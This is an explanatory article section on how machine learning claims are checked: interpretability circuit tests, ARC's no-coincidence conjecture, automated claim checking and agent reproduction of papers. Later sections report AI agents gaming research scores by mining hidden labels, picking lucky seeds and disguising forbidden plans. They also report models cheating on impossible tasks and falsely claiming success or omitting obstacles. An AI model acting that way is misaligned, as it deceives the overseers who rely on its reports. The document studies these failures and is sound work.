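A more demanding test swaps values inside the circuit. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that certain units hold the sum of the first two. Researchers run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then repeat the first run with those units' values copied from the second. If the explanation is right, the answer should change from 6 to 12, because the units now hold 9 and the third number is still 3. Researchers score the explanation by the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

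*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies this idea to a whole explanation at once. Researchers replace the values at each point in the network with values from randomly chosen inputs that, according to the explanation, should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation has left out something important. Gross and colleagues' proofs are similar, but they allow for the worst possible replacements instead of trying random ones.

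An explanation can pass intervention tests and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated another team's intervention experiments on a network they knew couldn't work the way that team's explanation describes, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. They conclude that these experiments can be strong evidence against an explanation but are weaker evidence for it.

The results also depend on how researchers do the patching. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's score can change a lot with details such as whether the replacement values are averages or come from another input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits on four small image-recognition tasks in the usual way, by checking sample images. Depending on the task, only 9.5% to 46.5% of these circuits still matched the full network for every image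 within a small distance of the samples.

Hadad and colleagues then joined each circuit to a copy of the full network and used the robustness tool α,β-CROWN to search for any nearby image on which the two differ too much. When they kept only changes to the circuit that passed this check, all the final circuits matched the network throughout the range and were only slightly larger. Finding each circuit took three to 50 minutes, compared with under a second for the usual method. Readers still have to trust α,β-CROWN, and these networks are tiny compared with language models.

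Random networks are a useful control. If a method finds explanations in a network with random weights that are as convincing as those it finds in a trained network, its findings are weak evidence about what the trained network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar pictures after the researchers randomised many of the network's weights. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which resemble crosscoders but usually cover a single layer. The patterns found in random language models scored about as well on a common measure of interpretability as those found in trained ones.

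### Many explanations for one network

Several different explanations can pass even a perfect test. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network combines six parts using *exclusive or* (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1, and its output always equals the second input. One part holds the second input, so it is enough by itself to produce the output. Another part holds the first input, and another holds the XOR of both inputs. Combining those two with XOR also gives the second input, because the first input cancels out. The single part and the pair are both circuits that match the network on all four input combinations, and neither contains a part that could be left out.

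Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data can determine a single set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, so that it was small enough for them to test every circuit. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

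They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be running. They found 159 places where every swap of internal values had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

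These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. XOR has only four cases to get right, and Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit even if a smaller one inside it also worked. But two different algorithms passed the swap test perfectly in the same network. Nobody knows how common this is in large language models, where it's impossible to list all the circuits.

Whether it matters which explanation is right depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, an engineer fixing a fault in a model can use any account that predicts what a change will do. But correct predictions on tested inputs aren't enough to show that a model has no hidden rule for rare inputs, because two accounts that agree on every tested input may disagree about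 the others.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to choose between competing explanations. They prefer those that are simple, predict new observations and are hard to adjust after a failure, and they consider compact proofs promising by these standards. (Jaburi also worked on the proofs for networks that combine reorderings.) Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because two completely different explanations may differ in size by only one unit. A preference for short proofs has the same weakness if two explanations lead to proofs of nearly equal length.

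### Between proof and sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid the problem of compounding errors by giving up worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, is developing *heuristic arguments* for this purpose. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the 100 leftover effects, it would predict a total shift of about 10. Someone who found a reason for the effects to push in the same direction could add it to the argument and correct the prediction.

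A heuristic argument also differs from sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this by estimating an average score. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and 520 of them score +1. The sample average is 0.04, but using it as the estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A heuristic argument starts from zero, because there is no known reason for the scores to lean either way, and adds only the checked scores, which sum to 40. The estimated average is then 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

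ARC wants to avoid relying on samples because a model might behave dangerously only on inputs so rare that no test includes one. It hopes to use the model's weights to estimate how often this happens. That will work only if every surprising regularity in a network has a reason that someone can write down and a computer can use.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this hope into a precise conjecture. The mathematician Timothy Gowers inspired it by proposing that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

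The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, which are chains of simple logic operations that never turn two different strings of bits into the same string. About a million 30-bit strings (2²⁰) end in ten 0s. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these strings would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of still ending in ten 0s, so we would expect about 1,024 to do so. The chance that none would is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If none do, the circuit must therefore have some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the ten 0s into ten 1s.

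For strings of 3*n* bits and endings of *n* 0s, the conjecture is that a single checking program exists that reads a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the surprising property, some advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The program's running time and the length of the advice may grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The first condition is completeness, but the second is weaker than soundness because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice is evidence rather than a certificate. According to ARC, raising the 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, which means roughly that every logic puzzle without a solution has a short proof that no solution exists.

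ARC sees a trained network as a similar coincidence, since random weights would almost never predict text well. ARC's researchers say that if the conjecture is false, they might stop believing that networks can be explained in their sense, and might change their research direction. But they don't expect people to understand the explanations. The advice might be a huge file that only a program can use. It would help predict a model's behaviour but wouldn't help anyone understand how the model works.

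### Objections and progress

One objection to the no-coincidence principle is that some coincidences have no reason. Jacob Hilton of ARC accepts this. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, around ten will be true by luck. The principle is meant to cover only coincidences that happen much more often than luck would predict. *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes, takes the view that the principle probably holds for many compressible systems, but not in general.

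Cryptography raises a more practical problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, nobody could feasibly find it by studying the finished network. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. This would require access to the whole run, which outsiders seldom have.

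The conjecture remains open, and ARC suspects that if it's true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. There is a little evidence from experiments, in which ARC's Eric Neyman reports that small reversible circuits with the surprising property had very obvious structure. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Dunbar and Aaronson looked for a version that concerns neural networks directly. They proved that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if each unit's activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLUs must be shifted downwards to meet the second condition.

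ARC has made more progress on estimating behaviour without samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output directly from its weights. They follow the distribution of inputs through the layers, tracking averages, how pairs of units vary together, and departures from a bell curve. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this sometimes took less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needs for the same accuracy.

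The advantage is larger for rare events. *N* samples give almost no information about an event with a probability far below 1/*N*. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about the same amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* with an error of less than 30%.

These results apply only to untrained networks. The accuracy guarantee is an average over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network, and training moves the weights away from the random ones that the method assumes. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each training step, using advice about the structure added in that step. In an overview of the agenda, an ARC researcher admits that the team doesn't yet fully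 understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

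## How many published claims a machine can check

Explanations of how a network works are among the hardest claims to check. Most machine learning papers make simpler claims, such as that one method beats another on four named datasets. A program can sometimes test such claims against the paper's own tables. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often this works.

An AI tool converted 33 research projects, mostly published papers, into a fixed format that links each claim to its evidence. An AI agent then went through all 243 claims. For each one, it either wrote a *declaration*, which names the numbers to compare, the cases the claim covers and the rule for rounding, or recorded why it couldn't. A second AI reviewer rejected declarations that changed the meaning of the claim. ARATest, a program that doesn't use a language model, then read the numbers from the tables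 and gave a verdict.

Checking a claim requires the list of cases it covers as well as the numbers. One of the claims concerns LCA distance, which measures how far apart a classifier's answer and the correct answer are in a tree of categories. According to the claim, LCA distance predicts a classifier's accuracy on four named sets of unusual images better than its accuracy on ordinary images does. The reported correlations support this on all four sets. On a fifth set, the new ImageNet test that Recht and colleagues collected, accuracy on ordinary images is the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582. The claim explicitly excludes that set, so a test that covered every row of the table would wrongly reject the claim.

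| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Held | 32 |
| Violated | 8 |
| Tested but undecided | 14 |
| Needs another method of checking | 123 |
| Meaning unclear | 49 |
| Evidence missing or unusable | 16 |
| Needs a run that nobody had done | 1 |

ARATest could therefore test 54 claims (22%) and decide 40 (16%). A machine could still check some of the 123 claims in the largest group. The kinds of claim ARATest can't handle include theorems, which a proof assistant might check, as well as qualitative analyses and explanations of how a network works internally.

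### A speed-up that doesn't match its table

One of the violated claims comes from a paper on APT, a method that shrinks a language model while fine-tuning it. The developers wrote that APT trains the model RoBERTa 8.4 times as fast as an older method. Their own table lists training times of 5,128.3 for the older method and 592.1 for APT. ARATest checks the claim as follows:

1. Both times are rounded to one decimal place, so the first lies between 5,128.25 and 5,128.35 and the second between 592.05 and 592.15.
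2. The ratio is therefore at least 5,128.25/592.15, or 8.660, and at most 5,128.35/592.05, or 8.662.
3. A rounded figure of 8.4 can stand for anything from 8.35 to 8.45. The two ranges don't overlap, so rounding can't explain the difference.

The developers confirmed the error. The number in the sentence matches a less precise table in the first version of the paper, so they probably updated the table and forgot the sentence. "Violated" means only that the sentence and the table can't both be right. In this case, the mistake made APT look slower than it was.

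He and his colleagues found one other numerical error, which the original researchers confirmed, and two smaller mismatches in the source material. The remaining four violations came from the conversion to the fixed format. For example, the conversion tool swapped two column headings in one project and turned cautious claims into strict ones in others.

Rounding is why seven of the 14 undecided claims couldn't be checked. For example, if a paper reports a gain of 21.8 points from rounded scores of 57.3 and 79.1, the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9. The claim is correct only if the gain is between 21.75 and 21.85, so the printed scores are consistent with it but can't confirm it.

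### Why refutations are easier to certify

The two training times contradict the APT claim. Anyone can confirm this by repeating the division, without the rest of the paper, and ARATest saves the numbers and the declaration in a small file for this purpose.

He and colleagues prove that this works for every violation of a *universal* claim, one that has to be true in all the cases it covers. The verdict on each case depends only on that case's own numbers. If some cases fail, they still fail after someone adds more cases, so the violation stands however much evidence arrives later. A pass has no such protection, because one new failing case reverses it. A refutation can therefore have a certificate where a confirmation can't, unless the claim covers a short list of cases and somebody has checked them all. (For claims that something exists, it's the other way round.)

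Some claims allow exceptions. If a group claims its method wins on at least eight of ten datasets, three losses refute the claim only if there are ten datasets in all, so the witness has to include every dataset.

Statistical claims also need a rule for error. He et al. had an AI agent rerun MMD-FUSE, a method for detecting whether two samples come from different sources. They required its average detection rate over several seeds to lie between 13% and 23%. One seed gave 23.5%, but the average was 20.75%, so the claim held. If they had applied the range to each seed separately, the same data would have refuted the claim.

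The choice of rule also affected a comparison of two values of one setting. The MMD-FUSE paper gives one value for a setting called the temperature, while the released code uses another. The paper's value lowered the detection rate by 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 5.3. He and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat the two values as equivalent if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero. The upper end was slightly above 5, so the verdict was "inconclusive", even though the interval excludes zero. The claim would have passed with a margin of 6 points and failed with a margin of 2. A witness against a statistical claim shows that the data break the declared rule, which will sometimes happen to a true claim when the error rate is 5%.

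### What a pass is worth

Once a declaration exists, ARATest is much more reliable than a language model reading the same table. In a test by He and colleagues, ARATest found all 553 errors planted in tables from two papers, while one language model found 342 and the same model with a calculator found 319.

The weak point is the step from the claim in a paper to the declaration. No person reviewed the declarations, and a researcher who writes one for their own claim could leave out the difficult cases. The study team also designed its tests using the same 243 claims, so the 22% may be too high for new papers. The team states that a pass doesn't certify a claim.

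Most of the 32 passes show only that a sentence agrees with a table, so a made-up table would also pass. Getting fresh evidence proved much harder than reading tables. In a trial on three of the projects, AI agents returned complete reports for only seven of 60 scheduled runs. The seven reports contained 11 verdicts, six "holds" and five "inconclusive".

### Tracing each number to a log

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a standard that reaches further back than the table. They call it *chain of evidence*, and it sets a requirement for each of four kinds of claim:

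- **Citations:** the cited work exists, and its content fits the description in the paper.
- **Numbers:** each figure matches a recorded output, such as a line in a log.
- **Methods:** the description matches the code.
- **Conclusions:** each one follows from the claims that support it.

ScientistOne is an AI system that writes papers to this standard. It tags each factual statement in its notes with a pointer to a log line, a score file or a reference, and a program confirms that the evidence exists and that the main score matches. Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers by five AI systems, including ScientistOne, and reran the submitted programs to check the scores. Only 42% of the worst system's scores matched. All 12 of the ScientistOne scores they checked matched, but the same team designed the standard, the audit and the system. The audit is only partly mechanical, because language models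 vote on whether a method's description fits its code.

Checking a figure against its log can expose different mistakes from checking it against a table. Someone who traced the 8.4 in the APT paper might have found a genuine older log, and only a comparison with the current table would show that the figure was out of date. A forged log would also meet the standard unless someone replayed part of the run.

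Few papers come with the code behind all their results. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Code had been released for 87% of the papers, but the agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. The agent also reported 609 discrepancies, often between what a paper describes and what its code does. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial.

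Research by AI agents has the same gap. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 agent-produced projects and found that 92 lacked enough evidence to be checked reliably, usually because a dataset or checkpoint was unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that developers had released code for 83% of 24 automated research systems but had released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

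### Asking agents to repeat the experiment

Readers who have no complete chain can try to reproduce the result, and AI agents now do some of this work. In PaperBench, an older test, agents had to replicate 20 papers without the original code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test built from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, it uses the experiment that needs the least computing to support the main claim, and it fixes the target, tolerance and computing budget in advance. One task is to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images.

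A language model graded the attempts from their logs and treated the agents' own verdicts as unproven. One agent reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10.

Salunkhe and colleagues also used an AI classifier to sort 687 papers from the conference by what each paper's researchers had released. The table shows the share of papers in each category and how often the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced the chosen result.

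| What the researchers released | Share of papers | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 13% | 12% |

(Another agent reached 15% on papers without code.) The other 10% of papers needed materials that nobody could get or made no empirical main claim. If we count those as failures and weight the agent's results by the shares in the table, the agent would reproduce the main result of about 27% of NeurIPS papers. The true rate could be lower, because the test leaves out the most expensive experiments. It could also be higher with better agents. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost. Recent models do very well on CORE-Bench, an easier test in which they rerun code that is known to work.

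An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against the paper. Agents that failed used only 29% of their computing budget on average. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never compared any part of it with the paper's figures. In another 76, the agent followed the method properly but missed the target, and nobody knows whether the agent, the hardware, the seed or the paper was responsible.

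Two larger efforts examined papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. The company SAI used agents to check all 168 papers selected for talks and completed 105 reproductions, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026). In 34 papers, more than 40% of the claims held up, and in eight, more than 80% did. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same two counts, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released checkpoint had 6.31% trained. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

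The other effort was a 19-day public event run by the AI platform Hugging Face. Participants used coding agents to check papers claim by claim and published logbooks of their work. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* explains that an automated judge reviewed these logbooks. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of 2,226 papers, and that 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23% of papers, at least one claim was refuted or disputed.

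Some of the confirmed problems were counterexamples that appeared only in longer runs than the original researchers had tried. But some supposed refutations were wrong, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A new experiment can fail because the agent changed the metric or dropped a baseline, and replaying its numbers won't reveal that. He and his colleagues therefore treat a failure in an agent's own experiment as a reason to investigate, not as a refutation.

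### How rough the estimates are

Theorems are the clearest candidates for a full certificate, but they are seldom the main result of a machine learning paper. In the sample that Salunkhe and colleagues sorted, only 5% of papers had no empirical main claim. This figure is an imperfect count of theoretical papers because it may include essays and surveys, and it misses theorems in empirical papers. The classifier also failed to finish its checks on 313 of the original 1,000 papers, and theoretical papers could be more common among those.

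The share of empirical claims a machine can check depends heavily on the tools and on what counts as "reproduced". ARATest could handle 17 of the 243 claims (7%) with only its most basic tests, compared with 22% for the full version. At the Hugging Face event, 51% of papers "reproduced" if one confirmed claim was enough, and 12% if it was not.

Nobody has a reliable figure for machine learning as a whole. A reasonable guess is that a program can currently check about a fifth of claims against the paper's own tables, but this guess comes from 33 projects that are not a random sample of the field. The share of claims that could be certified as true, rather than just as matching a table, is probably much smaller, and no study has measured it.

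## Trusting experiments run by AI when no certificate exists

Readers accept most empirical claims that lack a certificate partly because they trust the people who made them. They assume that a researcher with a reputation to lose didn't invent the runs, would have mentioned many failed attempts, and gave the rival method a fair chance. Readers can accept a Lean proof written by an AI system without these assumptions. When an AI system runs an experiment, a log or a cryptographic proof can provide evidence of the run and the score, but readers can no longer infer anything from knowing the researcher.

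There are reasons to be wary of AI systems as authors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

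Much of the debate concerns *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2026, Anthropic published two large trials of AI agents in this field.

### Agents with a score to raise

In April, Anthropic researchers gave agents a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one that is often wrong. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the *performance gap recovered*,

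PGR = (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and *m* is its accuracy with the method under test. If *w* is 60% and *c* is 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The correct test labels stayed on a separate server, but the agents could request scores from it as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents use the test set to choose methods.

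The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The idea with the highest score worked on both tasks, while the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production software, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they set up the larger trial badly, but the result doesn't show whether the setup or the idea was at fault.

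The agents also raised the score in ways that didn't solve the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics and programming tasks, agents found patterns in the data that gave away the answers, or ran the submitted code to see if it worked. The score then no longer measured learning from a weak supervisor, so the construct link failed. Other agents broke the sampling link. They tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest, or used the server's replies to work out some of the hidden labels.

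Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours. Testing on a different kind of question wasn't enough either, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data scored well on those questions too. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for their main result because it was harder to game, and they recommend testing every idea on entirely new datasets.

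### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The August trial had stricter controls. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a description of its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. Another copy of Claude checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

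A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The program combined these scores by taking their geometric mean, which rewards methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closed 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 20% overall, and one that closed 90% and 0% would score 0%.

On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

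For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could test a method and improve it, while the researchers never saw a score. For three of the faults, no human idea passed the checks with a score above zero, which seems more likely to reflect the lack of feedback than a lack of ability.

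The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise were normally distributed, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

According to the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the program rejected a method for damaging a model's general abilities only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The selected methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't certify that they are unchanged.

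They also searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method.

The true number of cheating cases could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the experiments and reviewed the suspected cases. If the model doesn't recognise some kind of cheating as wrong, it might cheat that way as a researcher and overlook it as a reviewer.

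Agents have one advantage over human researchers here because they worked inside a system that recorded every attempt. Readers therefore know that the best result came from about 150 attempts, a count that human researchers rarely publish. Readers still have to trust the company that ran the system.

### Judging research without a score

Both trials gave agents a number to improve, and the best models are now very good at that kind of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems and had a separate coding agent run the experiments the models designed. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, with an efficiency equivalent to having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. With only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

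Models do much worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. For *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI system. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores.

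The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs. Researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion agreed with the label in an estimated 77% of pairs. No other model that Baig and colleagues tested, including the newer Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than chance.

With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even Fable 5 is barely above chance. It's harder to say how far models trail people. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Commenting online on *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss their judgements. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

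Some of the models' errors may also be easy to fix. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but did far worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

TASTE measures agreement with experts' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so neither the 60% nor the 77% figure measures how often anyone can pick the research that would turn out better.

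### Can people check this research like any other science?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that people can evaluate much of alignment research the way they already evaluate biology or physics. Scientists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits other data, and what that interpretation predicts. They have made steady progress this way, even though few of these questions have a numerical answer. Carlsmith is less confident about conceptual research, such as arguments about how a superhuman AI system would behave, when neither experiments nor formal proofs can test it.

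Carlsmith thinks that automating empirical research would also help with conceptual research, by giving people better tools for judging it. Agents could run large numbers of experiments on how models behave in new situations, how to see what happens inside them, and how people can supervise work they don't fully understand. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to do biology or engineering face many of the same evaluation problems.

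One critic replied that even ordinary science depends on conceptual insight. Experiments on how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals gave two answers, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. The critic's explanation is that one experiment didn't measure what the researchers thought it did. Carlsmith answered that once somebody suggests such an explanation, further experiments can test it. The critic still worries that people can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper has a particular flaw, but can't check its claim that the paper has none.

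Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic, even about AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone. They imagine a company that relies on a large body of AI-run research to decide whether its next model is safe to release. In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes, but this company might discover a mistake only after a dangerous model had done irreversible harm. They also argue that seemingly routine safety tests involve many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model does.

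They expect the errors that get past review to be mostly the kinds reviewers are worst at catching. Suppose agents write 100 reports with a bug in the code and 100 that misinterpret a correct result, and reviewers catch 90 of the bugs but only ten of the misinterpretations. Of the 100 flawed reports that pass, 90 contain a misinterpretation. If developers then train the agents to win the reviewers' approval, the agents learn to avoid bugs but have little incentive to interpret results better. Reviewers approve more reports, and nearly all the remaining errors are misinterpretations.

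Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers might not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name from which the model being tested can infer the test's purpose.

The Anthropic trials don't settle this disagreement, because people chose the measures of success before the agents started. The 53% agreement in TASTE fits the pessimistic view better, since it suggests that experts often disagree about what good research looks like. But that figure is for short proposals, and experts might agree more about finished experiments.

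### Ten studies that share a flaw

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results. They describe ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one.

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model passes every study, and a dangerous one passes any given study 20% of the time. The model passes all ten studies.

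Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the model passes all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. The probability stays at 20% if a single flaw causes every error, because the ten studies then pass or fail together.

A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the studies share a flaw that lets every dangerous model pass. If they don't share it, their errors are independent, and each study has an error rate of 15.8%. Each study alone still has an overall error rate of 20%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20.

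| How the studies' errors are related | A dangerous model passes all ten | The model is dangerous, given ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw | 1 in 20 | 1 in 21 |
| Always the same flaw | 1 in 5 | 1 in 6 |

Examining the studies one at a time would show the same error rate in all three cases. In the middle case, adding another 90 studies of the same kind would leave the risk at about 1 in 21, but adding one study that had the same 20% error rate and didn't depend on the shared assumption would reduce it to about 1 in 100.

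Human researchers share flaws too, as the long use of a badly tuned AdamW baseline shows. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents make this problem worse, because many of them may have the same weights and training data. Agents can also produce far more studies, which makes shared assumptions harder to find. People could base their decision on a few key papers instead, but if an agent selects the papers, they have to trust its judgement.

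### Replication by a separate team

If another team gets the same result, that supports the run and score links even without a log, because an invented result would seldom recur. If the team uses new seeds and data, the matching result also supports the sampling link, and if it tunes the baseline itself, the result supports the design link too. Replication works best when the second team receives only the claim and a description of the method, since reusing the original code would repeat its bugs.

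Agents make replication much cheaper. In the August trial, the agents' model cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. But another copy of the same model could easily repeat the original mistake, so it's better to use people or a model from a different developer. A failed replication is hard to interpret, because agents still fail to reproduce most published results. Even a successful replication doesn't test the construct link if both teams use the same benchmark. Likewise, repeating the nerve-cell experiments would confirm both numbers without testing that link.

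### Fresh test data

Testing on data that neither the agents nor their developers have used mainly supports the sampling link. It would have exposed the lucky seeds and extracted labels in the April trial. The test set has to be large enough, though. The benchmarks in the August trial averaged about 200 examples, which gives a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points for a simple accuracy score.

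Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they treat only the last test, a set of simulated conversations, as unaffected by selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded those conversations, so the result depends on how that model classifies deception or bias.

Data from a different source can also give some support to the construct link. If a method reduces deception on only one benchmark, it may have taught the model to recognise that benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that agents working on a single benchmark didn't produce improvements that carried over to others.

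### Adversarial review

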